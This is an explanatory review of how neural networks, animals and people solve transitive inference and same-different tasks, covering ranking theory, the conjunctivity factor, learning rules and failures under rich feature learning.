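# Transitive Inference and Same-Different Tasks as Models of Relational Reasoning in Neural Networks

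## The two tasks and what counts as solving them

Researchers use two tasks from experimental psychology, transitive inference and same-different judgement, to study how artificial neural networks learn relations. A relation, such as "taller than" or "identical to", holds between items and does not belong to any one of them. Psychologists have given both tasks to children and animals for decades. Neither task requires language, so researchers can adapt the designs to networks with little change.

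A small transitive inference task has five items, A to E, in an order the learner must discover. Training covers only the four neighbouring pairs, called premise pairs: A beats B, B beats C, C beats D, and D beats E. The test presents pairs that training left out, such as B and D. A learner that picks B has correctly ordered two items it did not see together in training.

In a same-different task, the learner sees two symbols and labels the pair "same" or "different". Training might use a star, a cross and a triangle, with two stars labeled "same" and a star and a cross labeled "different". The test uses symbols that did not appear in training, such as two moons, or a moon and a key.

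In the transitive inference test, every item is familiar and only the pairing is new, so whatever the learner has stored about B and about D can help it. The same-different test uses new items, so nothing the learner has stored about the star helps with the moon. New items would make no sense in the transitive inference test, because no trained comparison would fix their place in the order.

In *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization*, Cheng and Lippl (2026) define the first task, transitive inference, over a ranking of n items, I₁ > I₂ > … > Iₙ. A pair (Iⱼ, Iₖ) is labelled +1 if Iⱼ ranks higher and −1 if it ranks lower. Every pair appears in both orders, so a learner gains nothing by always favouring the first position. Training uses adjacent pairs (|j − k| = 1), called premise pairs, and the test uses all other pairs (|j − k| ≥ 2). Ignoring order,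 there are n − 1 premise pairs and (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 test pairs, so a list of five items has four and six, and a list of seven has six and fifteen.

For the second task, Tong and Pehlevan (2025), in *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, draw a fixed number L of random symbols before training and build all training pairs from them, half "same" and half "different". At test they draw new symbols for every pair. This matters because a network could memorize the right label for each combination of the L training symbols, which would not help it label pairs of new symbols.

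Both training sets allow answers other than the one the experimenter hopes for. If A beats B and B beats C, C could still beat A, as in rock-paper-scissors. In *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025) conclude that because a strategy that learns only the neighbouring pairs does just as well in training on transitive inference, success on the other pairs reveals a bias in how the network learns rather than a capability as such. The same applies to the same-different task, where a network can fit the training labels perfectly by memorizing them.

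### Transitive inference in children and animals

The five-item design grew out of a dispute about children. The psychologist Jean Piaget held that children could not draw transitive inferences before about the age of seven. The classic problem had three terms: Alice is taller than Betty, and Betty is taller than Carol, so who is taller, Alice or Carol? Bryant and Trabasso (1971), in *Transitive Inferences and Memory in Young Children*, argued that children might fail this problem because they had forgotten the premises. Zentall (2023), in the review *Comparative Cognition Research Demonstrates the Similarity between Humans and Other Animals*, explains a second weakness. The premises only ever describe Alice as taller and never describe Carol that way, so a child can answer correctly without using Betty.

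Bryant and Trabasso addressed both difficulties by drilling children on four pairs of rods and then asking about B and D, each of which had been the longer rod in one pair and the shorter in another. Children as young as four chose correctly. This test needs at least five items, because every untrained pair in a smaller set includes an end item. With three items, the only untrained pair is AC, and with four, the untrained pairs are AC, BD and AD. Five items give exactly one untrained pair without an end item, and seven give six.

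In 1977 Brendan McGonigle and Margaret Chalmers adapted the procedure for squirrel monkeys. The monkeys were rewarded for choosing A over B, B over C, and so on down the list. On the test trials with B and D, the reward did not depend on the choice, so the monkeys could not learn the answer from the test. They preferred B to D. Zentall lists later successes in chimpanzees, rats, pigeons, pinyon jays, hooded crows, chicks and fish.

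A list that long made many researchers doubt that success depends much on logic. The obvious alternative, that animals choose whichever item has been rewarded more often, does not explain a preference for B over D, because each is rewarded when paired with one neighbour and not when paired with the other. More elaborate reward-based accounts do predict the preference. According to value transfer theory, a rewarded item passes some of its value to the item it is paired with. B is paired with A, which is always rewarded, while D is paired with C, which is rewarded only sometimes. Yet when Weaver and colleagues arranged the rewards so that B and D should receive equal transfers, their pigeons still preferred B. Zentall nonetheless judges that simple reinforcement models account for most of the published data if their parameters are suitably chosen.

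Experiments that set reward against order count against the view that animals solve transitive inference through reward associations. In *Transitive inference in humans and rhesus macaques after massed training*, Jensen, Alkan and colleagues (2017) began with a block of trials on only F and G, the last two items of a seven-item list, so that F was rewarded many times before the rest of the list appeared. An associative learner should then overrate F. The monkeys learned the whole list without disruption, and the human participants showed a bias towards F that they quickly lost. In *Reward associations do not explain transitive inference performance in monkeys*, Jensen, Alkan and colleagues (2019) varied the size of the rewards so that pursuing the larger reward always conflicted with following the order, and reward associations again failed to explain the choices. These results are stronger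 evidence than a good fit from a model with adjustable parameters, because the rival accounts predict different behaviour in these experiments. They leave open whether the animals reason from premises or merely compare learned ranks, and whether comparing ranks should be called inference.

Evidence from adult humans does not settle the question either. Zentall describes an experiment by Green and colleagues in which people learned the pairs by trial and error, with no hint that the items were ordered. They reliably chose B over D, and their success did not correlate with whether they could report the order afterwards.

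### Three behavioural signatures

Researchers can infer little from a correct choice about how the learner made it, so they compare accuracy across all pairs. Three patterns recur in humans and animals.

The symbolic distance effect is better performance on pairs that are further apart in the order. Symbolic distance is the number of ranks between two items, so B and C are at distance 1 and B and E are at distance 3. The effect helps distinguish two ways of solving the task. A learner that places the items along a line finds distant pairs easier, while a learner that chains the premises together one by one does worse on them because each extra step is another chance for error. Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, found both patterns in the same people. Accuracy rose with distance for a list participants had learned with feedback,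 and fell with distance when the items were new and the premises were shown on the screen.

The terminal item effect is better performance on pairs that include the first or last item. Geerts and colleagues point out that these pairs need no transitive generalization, since they can be solved by remembering that A always wins and the last item always loses. The effect is also hard to separate from the distance effect in a five-item list, where every pair at distance 3 or more contains an end item. Any advantage of AD over BD, for example, could come from A alone. A seven-item list allows a cleaner comparison because it has pairs without an end item at distances up to 4.

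The memorization effect is better performance on trained pairs than their symbolic distance alone would predict. Trained pairs are adjacent in the order, so a learner that relied only on rank should find them hardest.

*Asymmetric reinforcement learning facilitates human inference of transitive relations* (Ciranka, Linde-Domingo and colleagues, 2022) reports three experiments with 128 participants and eight items, in which people received feedback only on neighbouring pairs. They were right on about 70% of the untrained pairs, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy rose with the distance between items, but was higher on neighbouring pairs than that trend would predict. In two of the experiments, the best-fitting model combined a value for each item with a separate memory for the trained pairs. The model comparison was less clear in the third.

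A trained network may answer every pair correctly, in which case its accuracy shows no pattern across pairs. Kay, Biderman and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent neural dynamics and geometry for generalization in a transitive inference task*, deal with this by adding noise to the network's activity until it starts to make mistakes. Cheng and Lippl instead use the margin, which is the network's output multiplied by the correct label. If the label is −1, an output of −0.8 gives a margin of 0.8, while an output of +0.3 gives a margin of −0.3 and is wrong. A random disturbance is less likely to flip a decision with a large margin, so margins are used in place of the accuracies that psychologists measure.

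### The dispute over sameness

Papers on same-different judgement often open with a line from William James, who called the sense of sameness "the very keel and backbone of our thinking" in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). James was describing the mind's ability to think of the same thing again and to know that it is doing so, whether or not anything in the world stays the same. The laboratory task of comparing two stimuli captures a narrow part of this ability.

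Researchers disagree about who has even this narrow part. David Premack, who taught symbols to chimpanzees, argued in 1983 that judging sameness may require language or some form of symbolic training. *Same/Different Concept Learning by Capuchin Monkeys in Matching-to-Sample Tasks* (Truppa, Piano Mortari and colleagues, 2011) describes a version of the claim that covers only relations between relations. In tests of this ability, an animal sees a pair of identical icons and must pick another identical pair made of different icons. The paper also cites evidence against the claim, since gorillas and orangutans with no symbol training have passed such tests.

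Another objection is that animals may pass by using a perceptual shortcut. Many experiments show a grid of icons that are all alike or all different. A grid of sixteen identical icons looks uniform, while one of sixteen different icons looks busy, so an animal can respond to the amount of variety, which researchers call entropy, without comparing individual icons. Baboons that had mastered sixteen-icon grids fell to chance as the experimenters reduced the displays to two icons. Truppa and colleagues saw something similar in five capuchins. With a large set of two-icon displays, all five were still at chance after 9,600 trials each, and successful matching of new stimuli appeared only after the experimenters switched to displays with more icons.

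The shortcut does not explain every result. In a study by Katz and Wright that Zentall describes, pigeons saw one photograph and then another, and had to peck the second if it matched the first and a white square if it did not. They transferred the rule very well to new photographs. *Macphail (1987) Revisited* describes two problems with transfer tests. A new colour may resemble a trained one, which inflates the animal's score, and pigeons are wary of anything new, which lowers it. Tong and Pehlevan take from this literature the idea of a spectrum from perceptual behaviour, which needs exhaustive training and depends on irrelevant detail, to conceptual behaviour, which is learned quickly and does not depend on such detail. They place neural networks on the same spectrum. Debate about such networks has continued since 1999, when Gary Marcus and colleagues reported that they fail a sameness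 task that seven-month-old infants pass.

### The networks

A neural network takes numbers as input, so researchers first turn each item into a vector, a list of numbers that can also be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions. Kay and colleagues use a random list of 100 numbers for each item. Cheng and Lippl make the vectors orthogonal, or at right angles to each other, so that all pairs of items are equally similar and an item's vector contains no information about its rank. The activity that an input produces inside the network is also a vector, called the network's representation of the input. Much of the research examines how these representations are positioned relative to one another.

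The simplest network in this literature is the multilayer perceptron. Its input passes through a layer of hidden units to an output, and nothing flows backwards. The version that Tong and Pehlevan study computes

f(x) = (1 / γ√d) · Σᵢ aᵢ φ(wᵢ · x)

where x is the two item vectors joined end to end and d is the length of one of them. Each hidden unit i multiplies the input by its own weights wᵢ and adds up the result. The function φ sets negative sums to zero, and the output adds the units together with readout weights aᵢ. A positive output means "same". Training adjusts the weights in small steps that reduce the error on the training pairs.

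A convolutional network, designed for images, slides small filters over the picture so that the same detector for an edge or a corner works at every position, and later layers combine their outputs. Recurrent networks feed their activity back into themselves, which lets them retain information over time. Kay and colleagues use them for a version of transitive inference in which the second item appears only after the first has gone. A transformer, the design behind today's large language models, receives a sequence of vectors and computes how much each position should draw on each of the others, an operation called attention. It can learn an order by storing it in the weights during training (in-weights learning) or by using premises supplied in the input, without changing the weights (in-context learning).

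Networks of any of these designs can also differ in learning richness, which is how much their internal representations change in training. In the lazy regime, the hidden units keep nearly the same responses they had with their random starting weights, and the network fits the labels by combining those responses differently. In the rich regime, the hidden units themselves become tuned to the task. The number γ in the formula controls richness. Dividing by a small γ magnifies the output, so a tiny change in the weights is enough to fit the labels, and the hidden layer hardly changes. With γ = 1, the weights have to change much more.

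Rich learning appears to help networks on the same-different task but hurt them on transitive inference. Tong and Pehlevan find that rich networks learn the same-different task from far fewer symbols than lazy networks do. Lippl, Kay and colleagues (2024), in *A mathematical theory of relational generalization in transitive inference*, find that rich networks generalize poorly on transitive inference, while networks with fixed representations do well.

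### Why the tasks are so small

Kay and colleagues point out that researchers often study relational reasoning through language or navigation, where many relations operate at once and it is hard to derive a testable hypothesis about what the neurons are doing. They chose transitive inference because it has a single relation, yet N premises generate on the order of N² questions, enough to show a detailed pattern of successes and errors. Small tasks also let researchers control what a network has learned beforehand. Geerts and colleagues note that it is difficult to tell whether a large language model's answer draws on the prompt or its training data, whereas a network trained from scratch on seven arbitrary images has no prior information about their order. Some set-ups are also simple enough to solve with pen and paper. Cheng and Lippl fix the hidden weights at random and train only the readout,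 so they can write a formula for the output on every pair.

These simplifications remove much of what makes relations difficult outside the laboratory. Most people know at once that windmills are larger than toasters, an example from Russin and colleagues, because of everything else they know about windmills. Items designed to be orthogonal exclude such knowledge. Real orders also have exceptions. Cheng and Lippl point to the starting hands in Texas Hold'em poker, where the relation "more likely to win against" is sometimes circular. They also fix the hidden weights to make the mathematics tractable, so their model does not learn new features, which is one of the main things larger networks do. Tong and Pehlevan define sameness as exact identity, up to a little noise, and do not address when two things count as the same after a rotation, or in one context but not in another.

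## How training on neighbouring pairs produces a ranking

### Why an additive network must rank its items

A network that encodes the two items of a pair separately can store an order but cannot store a cycle. Suppose that some hidden units respond only to the first item and the others only to the second, which makes the representation additive. The readout adds up their weighted activities, so the output is a score for the first item plus a score for the second. Because every pair appears in both orders with opposite labels, an item's score in the second position comes out as the negative of its score in the first. If rⱼ is the first-position score of item j, the output is

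f(j, k) = rⱼ − rₖ

and a positive output means that item j ranks higher.

If the network answers correctly on AB and BC, then r_A > r_B and r_B > r_C. Therefore r_A > r_C, so the network must also answer correctly on AC, a pair that was not in its training data. The network cannot represent a rock-paper-scissors cycle, because that would also require r_C > r_A. The output on AC is the sum of the outputs on AB and BC, because r_A − r_C = (r_A − r_B) + (r_B − r_C). If training brings the output on every neighbouring pair to exactly 1, the output is 2 on AC and 4 on AE.

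Training on neighbouring pairs determines the gaps between the ranks but not their overall level. Ranks of 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 give the same answers as 2, 1, 0, −1, −2. Training that starts from zero weights produces the second set, which has the smaller sum of squares.

In *Transitive reasoning as linear classification*, Ferrera, Lippl and colleagues (2026) get the same kind of result from least squares, the standard method for fitting a line to data, with no explicit assumption about order or transitivity. When they apply the fitted classifier to single items, it returns ordered ranks, and choosing between two items amounts to subtracting one rank from the other.

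The argument also has a geometric form. DiAntonio (2023) proves that for any ranking of a set of symbols there is a line, a "geometrical mental line", onto which the network's representations of the symbols project in the right order. If the item vectors are orthogonal and have length 1, multiplying each vector by its item's intended rank and adding the results gives the direction of this line. The dot product of an item's vector with this sum is the item's rank, because all the other vectors are at right angles to it. Such a line exists for every possible order, including the wrong ones, so training on neighbouring pairs still has to select the right one.

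Networks made transitive choices long before this theory existed. Cheng and Lippl cite a 2001 example by De Lillo, Floreano and Antinucci, who trained a simple, fully connected network with backpropagation, the standard algorithm for adjusting weights layer by layer. The additive argument shows that one trained layer of weights is enough for transitive choices if the two items stay separate.

### The conjunctivity factor

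Most networks combine the two items in their hidden units. For example, a hidden unit might receive 2 from A in the first position, −3 from B in the second and 1 from C in the second. The unit sets negative sums to zero, so its activity is 0 for AB and 3 for AC. A's effect on the unit depends on its partner, so the representation is partly conjunctive. A fully conjunctive network could learn AB and BC as two unrelated facts, which would imply nothing about AC.

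Lippl and colleagues showed that for a network with fixed representations, a single number determines how it behaves between these extremes. Cheng and Lippl restate the derivation for a very wide hidden layer with fixed random weights. What the readout learns depends only on how similar the hidden activity is for different pairs. Their similarity measure multiplies the activities unit by unit and adds up the products. Because the items are orthogonal and interchangeable, the similarity of two pairs can take only three values:

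- κₛ if the pairs are identical, such as AB and AB
- κₒ if they overlap, which means they have one item in common in the same position, such as AB and AC
- κ_d if they are distinct, such as AB and CD

AB and BC also count as distinct, since B is second in one and first in the other. The conjunctivity factor is

α = 1 − 2(κₒ − κ_d) / (κₛ − κ_d)

The baseline is the similarity of distinct pairs, κ_d. In an additive network, each item contributes half of a pair's similarity to itself, so two pairs that share one item have exactly half of the full similarity above the baseline, and α = 0. If sharing an item makes no difference, the similarity of overlapping pairs, κₒ, equals κ_d and α = 1. In a wide layer of units that set negative sums to zero (ReLU units), the similarities of identical, overlapping and distinct pairs are in the proportions 1, 0.61 and 0.32. Sharing an item then raises similarity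 by 0.29, a little under half of the 0.68 between identical and distinct pairs, so α is about 0.15. Cheng and Lippl put typical values of α for networks with one hidden layer between 0 and 0.3, so these networks are much closer to additive than to conjunctive.

### Why small weights favour a ranking

A network with α above 0 could memorize every neighbouring pair, so the additive argument no longer guarantees transitive answers. Lippl and colleagues attribute the ranking in this case to norm minimization, a preference for the solution with the smallest weights. Gradient descent produces this preference without an added penalty on the weights. Each step changes the readout weights by a multiple of the hidden activity that some training pair produced, so weights that start at zero are always a linear combination of these activities. Of all the solutions that fit the labels, training therefore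 reaches the one with the smallest sum of squared weights.

Cheng and Lippl show what this implies by rewriting the hidden layer in a simpler form. Any layer with the three similarities above is equivalent, after a rotation, to a code with four parts: one unit for each possible first item, one for each possible second item, one for each combination of items, and one that is always active. For five items that makes 5 + 5 + 25 + 1 = 36 units. The rotation changes neither the similarities nor the size of the weights, so the two networks learn the same thing. The always-active unit drops out because the labels are symmetric, and the output becomes

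f(j, k) = rⱼ − rₖ + tⱼₖ

where tⱼₖ is a term specific to one pair.

The conjunctivity factor sets how strongly the different units respond. A weakly active unit needs a large readout weight to have much effect, and large weights are what training avoids. Up to a constant factor, the sum of squared weights is

C = 2/(1 − α) · Σ rⱼ² + 1/α · Σ tⱼₖ²

with each trained pair counted once. When α is small, pair-specific terms are expensive and ranks are cheap. When α is close to 1, the reverse holds.

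The pair-specific term for a pair that never appears in training, such as BD, stays at zero because it would increase the quantity being minimized without helping to fit the training data. The output for an untrained pair is therefore rⱼ − rₖ, as in the additive network. Partly conjunctive networks thus answer new pairs from a ranking, even though they memorize part of the answer to every trained pair. This does not yet show that the ranks are in the right order.

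### A worked example with five items

Suppose the network must output exactly 1 on AB, BC, CD and DE, so that r_A − r_B + t_AB = 1, and likewise for the other three pairs. With α = 0, the network cannot use the pair-specific terms such as t_AB, and the ranks of A to E are 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2.

With α = 0.15, each squared rank costs 2/0.85 = 2.35 and each squared pair-specific term costs 1/0.15 = 6.67. Setting the derivatives of the cost to zero gives a simple rule for the middle items. The rank of B is

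r_B = (1 − α)/2 · (r_A + r_C)

and similar equations hold for C and D. If α were 0, each middle item would sit exactly halfway between its neighbours, which is why the ranks of an additive network are evenly spaced. With α = 0.15 the multiplier is 0.425 and not 0.5, so every middle item lies closer to zero than the halfway point. C is at 0 by symmetry, so r_B = 0.425 r_A. The condition for the end item is r_A = (1 − α)/(1 + α) · (1 + r_B), or 0.739 (1 + r_B). Together the two equations give r_A = 1.08 and r_B = 0.46, and the full set of ranks is 1.08, 0.46, 0, −0.46, −1.08.

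| Pairs | Symbolic distance | Difference in rank | Pair-specific term | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB, DE | 1 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| BC, CD | 1 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| BD | 2 | 0.92 | 0 | 0.92 |
| AC, CE | 2 | 1.08 | 0 | 1.08 |
| AD, BE | 3 | 1.54 | 0 | 1.54 |
| AE | 4 | 2.16 | 0 | 2.16 |

Every untrained pair has a positive margin, so the network orders all of them correctly. The total penalty is 12.3, compared with 23.5 for fitting the neighbours by rank alone and 26.7 for fitting them by memory alone. Combining rank and memory gives a lower total because the penalty depends on squares, and two contributions of about one half have a smaller sum of squares than a single contribution of 1.

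For a list of n items, Cheng and Lippl give the ranks as

rⱼ = sinh(((n + 1)/2 − j)λ) / [sinh((n + 1)λ/2) − sinh((n − 1)λ/2)], with cosh λ = 1/(1 − α)

Because sinh is an increasing function, the ranks decrease from each item to the next for every list length and every α between 0 and 1. An explicit penalty on large weights increases λ, which shrinks the ranks without changing their order.

Even when the network ranks the items correctly, the margins between them can be small. In the five-item list, the margin on BD falls to 0.18 when α = 0.5 and to about 0.005 when α = 0.9, small enough for slight noise to flip the answer. Margins also shrink in longer lists. With α = 0.15 and fifteen items, the margin between the two items on either side of the middle one is only 0.05. The guarantee of a correct order also assumes that the hidden layer stays fixed, so it can fail in networks that learn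 in the rich regime.

### The three signatures in the ranks

All three behavioural signatures appear in the table. Among untrained pairs, the margin grows with symbolic distance, from 0.92 on BD to 2.16 on AE. Russin and colleagues show that, under simple assumptions about noise, comparisons of stored ranks become more accurate with distance, even though each takes the same effort.

The terminal item effect appears at distance 2, where AC and CE each have a margin of 1.08 and BD has 0.92. A is only ever the higher item in training, so raising its rank helps with AB and doesn't make any other training pair harder to fit. Raising B helps with BC but makes AB harder to fit, which limits how far B rises. The gap between A and B is therefore wider than the gap between B and C.

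In a seven-item list with α = 0.15, the ranks are 1.20, 0.62, 0.26, 0, −0.26, −0.62 and −1.20. Pairs without an end item have margins of 0.53 to 0.62 at distance 2, 0.89 at distance 3 and 1.24 at distance 4, so the distance effect does not depend on the end items.

The memorization effect comes from the pair-specific terms. Rank alone would give BC a margin of 0.46, and these terms add the 0.54 that brings it to 1. In this example the trained pairs have larger margins than BD, which does not match the animal data. Jensen, Terrace and Ferrera (2019), in *Discovering Implied Serial Order Through Model-Free and Model-Based Learning*, report that non-human animals make most of their errors on neighbouring pairs, even after tens of thousands of training trials on them. A lower conjunctivity factor removes the mismatch. With α = 0.1, the margin on BD is 1.17 and the neighbouring pairs again have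 the smallest margins. The theory therefore permits either pattern, and researchers would need an independent estimate of α for an animal's brain to test it on this point.

Geerts and colleagues trained a transformer on neighbouring pairs, and it showed strong distance and terminal item effects but no clear memorization effect. An α near zero would reduce the memorization effect, though the theory does not strictly apply to the transformer because its representations change during training.

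Cheng and Lippl tested the theory in a setting further from its assumptions by fine-tuning four small pretrained language models, with one to four billion parameters, on orders of nine sports teams. Each question asked whether one team would beat another, and training covered only neighbouring teams. The models generalized to pairs of teams that they had not seen together. When the researchers trained either all the weights or only the readout, accuracy was higher for teams further apart and for those nearer the ends. LoRA, which uses fewer computing resources and restricts how the weights can change, gave weaker results but not systematically wrong answers. The pattern was different when the researchers trained all the weights on poker hands, about which the models already had some information. In that case, the models generalized better among hands later in the order. The theory treats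 all items as interchangeable, so it is reasonable that it failed here.

### A single neuron that learns ranks from mistakes

So far the ranks have come from finding the weights that best fit a whole set of pairs, but an animal meets the pairs one at a time. Yang and Maass (2026), in *The inherent capacity of neurons to learn order relations*, show that a single neuron can learn the ranks this way. Its output for an item with vector a is the item's estimated rank, w · a, where w is the neuron's vector of weights. The neuron stands in for a population in the lateral intraparietal area, a brain region where activity varies mostly along one dimension.

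Their Rank Learning Rule changes the weights only after a mistake. Suppose the neuron receives the information that item j ranks above item i. If its output for j already exceeds its output for i by a margin δ, nothing happens. Otherwise

w ← w + η(aⱼ − aᵢ)

where η is the learning rate. Yang and Maass use δ = 1 and η = 0.1. If the item vectors are orthogonal and have length 1, each update raises j by 0.1 and lowers i by 0.1.

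The updates for different pairs interfere. Starting from zero, five updates on AB put A at 0.5 and B at −0.5. Eight updates on BC then raise B to 0.3 and lower C to −0.8. A is now only 0.2 above B, so the neuron needs more updates on AB, and it is not obvious that these corrections ever stop.

The Rank Convergence Theorem of Yang and Maass guarantees that the neuron makes only finitely many updates, for any order of the items and any sequence of pairs. It is a counterpart of a classic result about the perceptron, an early single-neuron classifier, and follows from the standard perceptron argument. Let w\* be a weight vector that ranks all the items correctly with gaps of at least 1. Every update adds at least η to the product w · w\*, so after m updates this product is at least ηm. Updates occur only when the neuron's current gap is too small, which limits how much each one can lengthen w,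 so the length of w grows no faster than the square root of m. Since w · w\* cannot exceed the product of the lengths of w and w\*, m has an upper limit. For ten orthogonal items of length 1, trained on neighbours with the default settings, the limit is 1,815 updates.

In simulations with ten items and training on neighbouring pairs only, the ranks first came out in the correct order after 93.6 updates on average, well before every gap had reached the margin δ. Learning was still fast when the item vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.1 (0 means orthogonal and 1 means the same direction). Yang and Maass estimate that the codes for different concepts in the human medial temporal lobe have similarities between 0.02 and 0.08, so the brain's codes appear to be orthogonal enough for fast learning.

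The learned ranks form an S-shape, with wide gaps at the ends and narrow ones in the middle. Yang and Maass use this shape to explain the terminal item effect. Updates push an end item in only one direction, but push the items in between both up and down. They compare the result with data from two monkeys and a group of people who learned six images and were more accurate on neighbouring pairs near the ends.

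This explanation depends on when training stops. Yang and Maass plot the ranks at the moment the order first becomes correct. If training on neighbours continues until no updates remain, and the item vectors are orthogonal with length 1, every neighbouring gap ends up between 1 and 1.2. The ranks are then almost evenly spaced, and the terminal item effect nearly disappears. In the partly conjunctive network, the effect remains after the network has fitted every pair exactly. Training animals far beyond the point of success could help distinguish the two explanations, provided their accuracy did not reach 100%.

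The Rank Learning Rule is closely related to work on the geometrical mental line. *Ranking and serial thinking* (2024) describes how a network can learn such a line with the delta rule, which adjusts the weights in proportion to the size of the error. As Yang and Maass point out, this method needs a target for each pair. The target for neighbours can always be 1, but the target for a pair such as BE would be the distance between B and E in the order, which the network has not yet learned. The Rank Learning Rule needs only the order of the two items, so it can also learn from pairs that are not neighbours.

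### Models that learn a value for each item

Psychologists have long explained transitive inference with models in which each item acquires a value from rewards or from wins and losses. These models also rank the items, but the simplest ones fail when training covers only neighbours, because all the items between the two ends are rewarded equally often. As Jensen and colleagues point out, storing a separate value for an item in each pair does not help, because the learner would know nothing about that item in a new pair. A fully conjunctive network has the same weakness.

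Ciranka and colleagues start from a model in which each win moves an item's value Q towards 1 and each loss moves it towards −1. With feedback on neighbours only, the model learns about little more than the two ends of the list. They repair it by making expected results count for less:

Q_winner ← Q_winner + ε(1 − d − Q_winner)

Q_loser ← Q_loser + ε(−1 + d − Q_loser)

Here ε is the learning rate and d = g(Q_winner − Q_loser), where the constant g sets how much an expected result reduces the update. Once A has a high value, B's defeat by A is expected and lowers B's value only slightly. B's win over C is less expected, so B's value rises above C's, and the ordering spreads inwards from the ends.

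The ranks in this model settle into the same pattern as the network's. Setting the average change in a middle item's value to zero gives Q_A + Q_C = 2(1 + 1/g) Q_B. The worked example obeys the same equation with 1/(1 − α) in place of 1 + 1/g. With g = 8, the value used in their simulations, the pattern matches that of a network with α = 0.11, apart from an overall scale. The separate memory for trained pairs in their best-fitting models corresponds to the network's pair-specific term, but the network adds the two contributions, while the model follows whichever gives the stronger preference.

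Ciranka and colleagues found one feature of human learning that the small-weight theory does not predict. In their simulations with feedback on neighbours, the model did best when it updated only the winner or only the loser of each pair. Of the 128 people who learned under these conditions, 64 showed an extreme bias towards updating winners and 15 towards updating losers. Updating only winners squeezes the high values together, so FH should be easier than AC in a list from A to H, and participants showed this pattern early in training. The ranks in the network are symmetric about the middle of the list, so the two pairs should be equally hard. In a separate experiment, 17 people received feedback on every pair, and a model that updated winners and losers equally fitted best, as the simulations had suggested.

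Repeating a single pair can distort the ranking in value models. Suppose a learner who knows a seven-item list sees FG over and over. Under the simplest rule, F is always the correct choice, so its value climbs towards 1, above the values of items that should rank higher. The repaired rule reduces this distortion but does not prevent it. With g = 8 and ordinary training, it places E at −0.05 and F at −0.12. A long enough run of FG trials moves F to 0.06, and the model then wrongly ranks F above E. Monkeys that began with a block of FG trials nonetheless learned the whole list without disruption.

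The Rank Learning Rule avoids this problem because further FG trials change nothing once F is far enough above G. A network trained until it fits every neighbouring pair exactly also ends with the same ranks however often each pair appeared, although F may be too high during training. *Implicit Value Updating Explains Transitive Inference Performance* describes another solution, a model called betasort, which stores each item's position along a line and the uncertainty of that position. Betasort updates items that are off the screen as well as those on it, so massed trials on one pair introduce less bias.

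*Reward associations do not explain transitive inference* tested cases where reward size conflicted with order. The results are evidence against models that learn the size of rewards, but not against Ciranka and colleagues' model, whose values depend only on which item won. Jensen and colleagues simulated six models under the same conditions and found that those with an explicit representation of order succeeded in a wider range of situations. None of the six reproduced everything that animals do.

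## When the ranking fails: strong feature learning and exceptions to the order

### A local code in networks that learn strongly

The ranking in the previous section depends on a hidden layer that stays fixed while training adjusts only the readout. Lippl and colleagues also trained networks in the rich regime, where the hidden units change to suit the task. Rich learning improves generalization on many tasks, but on transitive inference these networks behaved anomalously and did poorly on untrained pairs. Lippl and colleagues put the result more mildly in an earlier preprint, reporting that rich networks deviate from living subjects and "can make generalization errors".

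Researchers usually control richness by changing the size of the starting weights. *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?* (Lippl and Stachenfeld, 2024) uses a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units and multiplies its standard starting weights by a factor between 1 (lazy) and one millionth (rich). If the weights start near zero, the hidden weights have to grow before the network can fit any label, so training determines them almost entirely.

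Lippl and colleagues explain the failure by norm minimization, the same preference for small weights that produced the ranking in fixed networks. In a rich network, this preference also applies to the hidden weights and favours a local code, which handles different parts of the list separately and is not transitive.

A hand-built example with seven items, A to G, shows how smaller weights can lead to wrong answers, although a trained network need not find exactly this solution. One way to fit the six neighbouring pairs uses a single ReLU unit for "the first item is higher" and a mirror-image unit for the opposite answer. In the first unit, the weights for the first item fall steadily from 0.87 for A to −0.65 for G, the weights for the second item rise from −0.65 to 0.87, and the readout weight is 1.96. This solution ranks the items and orders every pair correctly. Its squared weights sum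 to 15.4 across both layers.

Splitting the neighbouring pairs between two units lowers the total to 13.0, because no unit needs weights that span the whole list. One unit detects AB, BC, EF and FG, a second detects CD and DE, and each has a mirror image. The output on every neighbouring pair is still exactly 1. But the first unit needs a positive weight for E in first position to detect EF, and a positive weight for C in second position to detect BC, so it responds to E followed by C as strongly as to a real neighbouring pair. The network's output on CE is 0, a tie, and its outputs on BE and CF are −0.17, which is wrong. It still orders BD, DF and BF correctly.

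The outcome depends on the length of the list. With five items, the ranking has a penalty of 9.5 and a similar split has a penalty of 10.3, so keeping the weights small favours the ranking.

### Trained networks that do generalize

Other networks whose internal weights change in training do generalize. Kay and colleagues trained 200 recurrent networks for each setting, each with 100 hidden units, on seven items. Every network learned all the training pairs. The table shows how many also answered every untrained pair correctly.

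| Strength of initial recurrent weights | Penalty on weights and activity | Input and recurrent weights trained | Only recurrent weights trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 200 | 200 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 200 | 181 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 198 | 165 |
| 2 | none | 192 | 110 |
| 4 (input weights also larger) | none | 162 | 65 |

The networks in the top rows, which had small starting weights, did best. Small starting weights usually make learning richer, so this result suggests that richness alone did not cause the failure. Networks that could also change their input weights did better than those that could not. Kay and colleagues also trained a multilayer perceptron on the version of the task without a delay, and it generalized in all 100 runs.

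The recurrent units may explain part of the difference. They use tanh, which is almost linear for small inputs, so a network with small weights stays close to an additive one, whereas the local code above relies on ReLU units that switch off completely. Some rows of the table differ in both the penalty and the starting weights, so comparing them doesn't separate the two effects. But the first and second rows differ only in the penalty, the second and third only in the starting weights, and both comparisons support the same conclusion.

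The transformer that Geerts and colleagues trained on a fixed order has only attention layers. It has no ordinary hidden layer where detectors for particular pairs could form, which may make a ranking easier to learn. Singh (2026), in *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, used a one-layer transformer that has such a hidden layer and trained it on neighbouring pairs from lists of 10, 15 and 20 items. Each item has a single embedding, a learned vector that the network uses whether the item comes first or second in a pair.

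Singh's network learned the training pairs almost at once. Accuracy on untrained pairs rose later, as the embeddings moved towards a line, and with 15 items the correlation between position on the line and rank reached 0.96. With further training, both accuracy and alignment declined. Without weight decay, which shrinks the weights at every step, the embeddings never formed a line. Singh reports the results from the point where accuracy on untrained pairs peaked, which is favourable because a researcher without the test answers would not know when to stop training.

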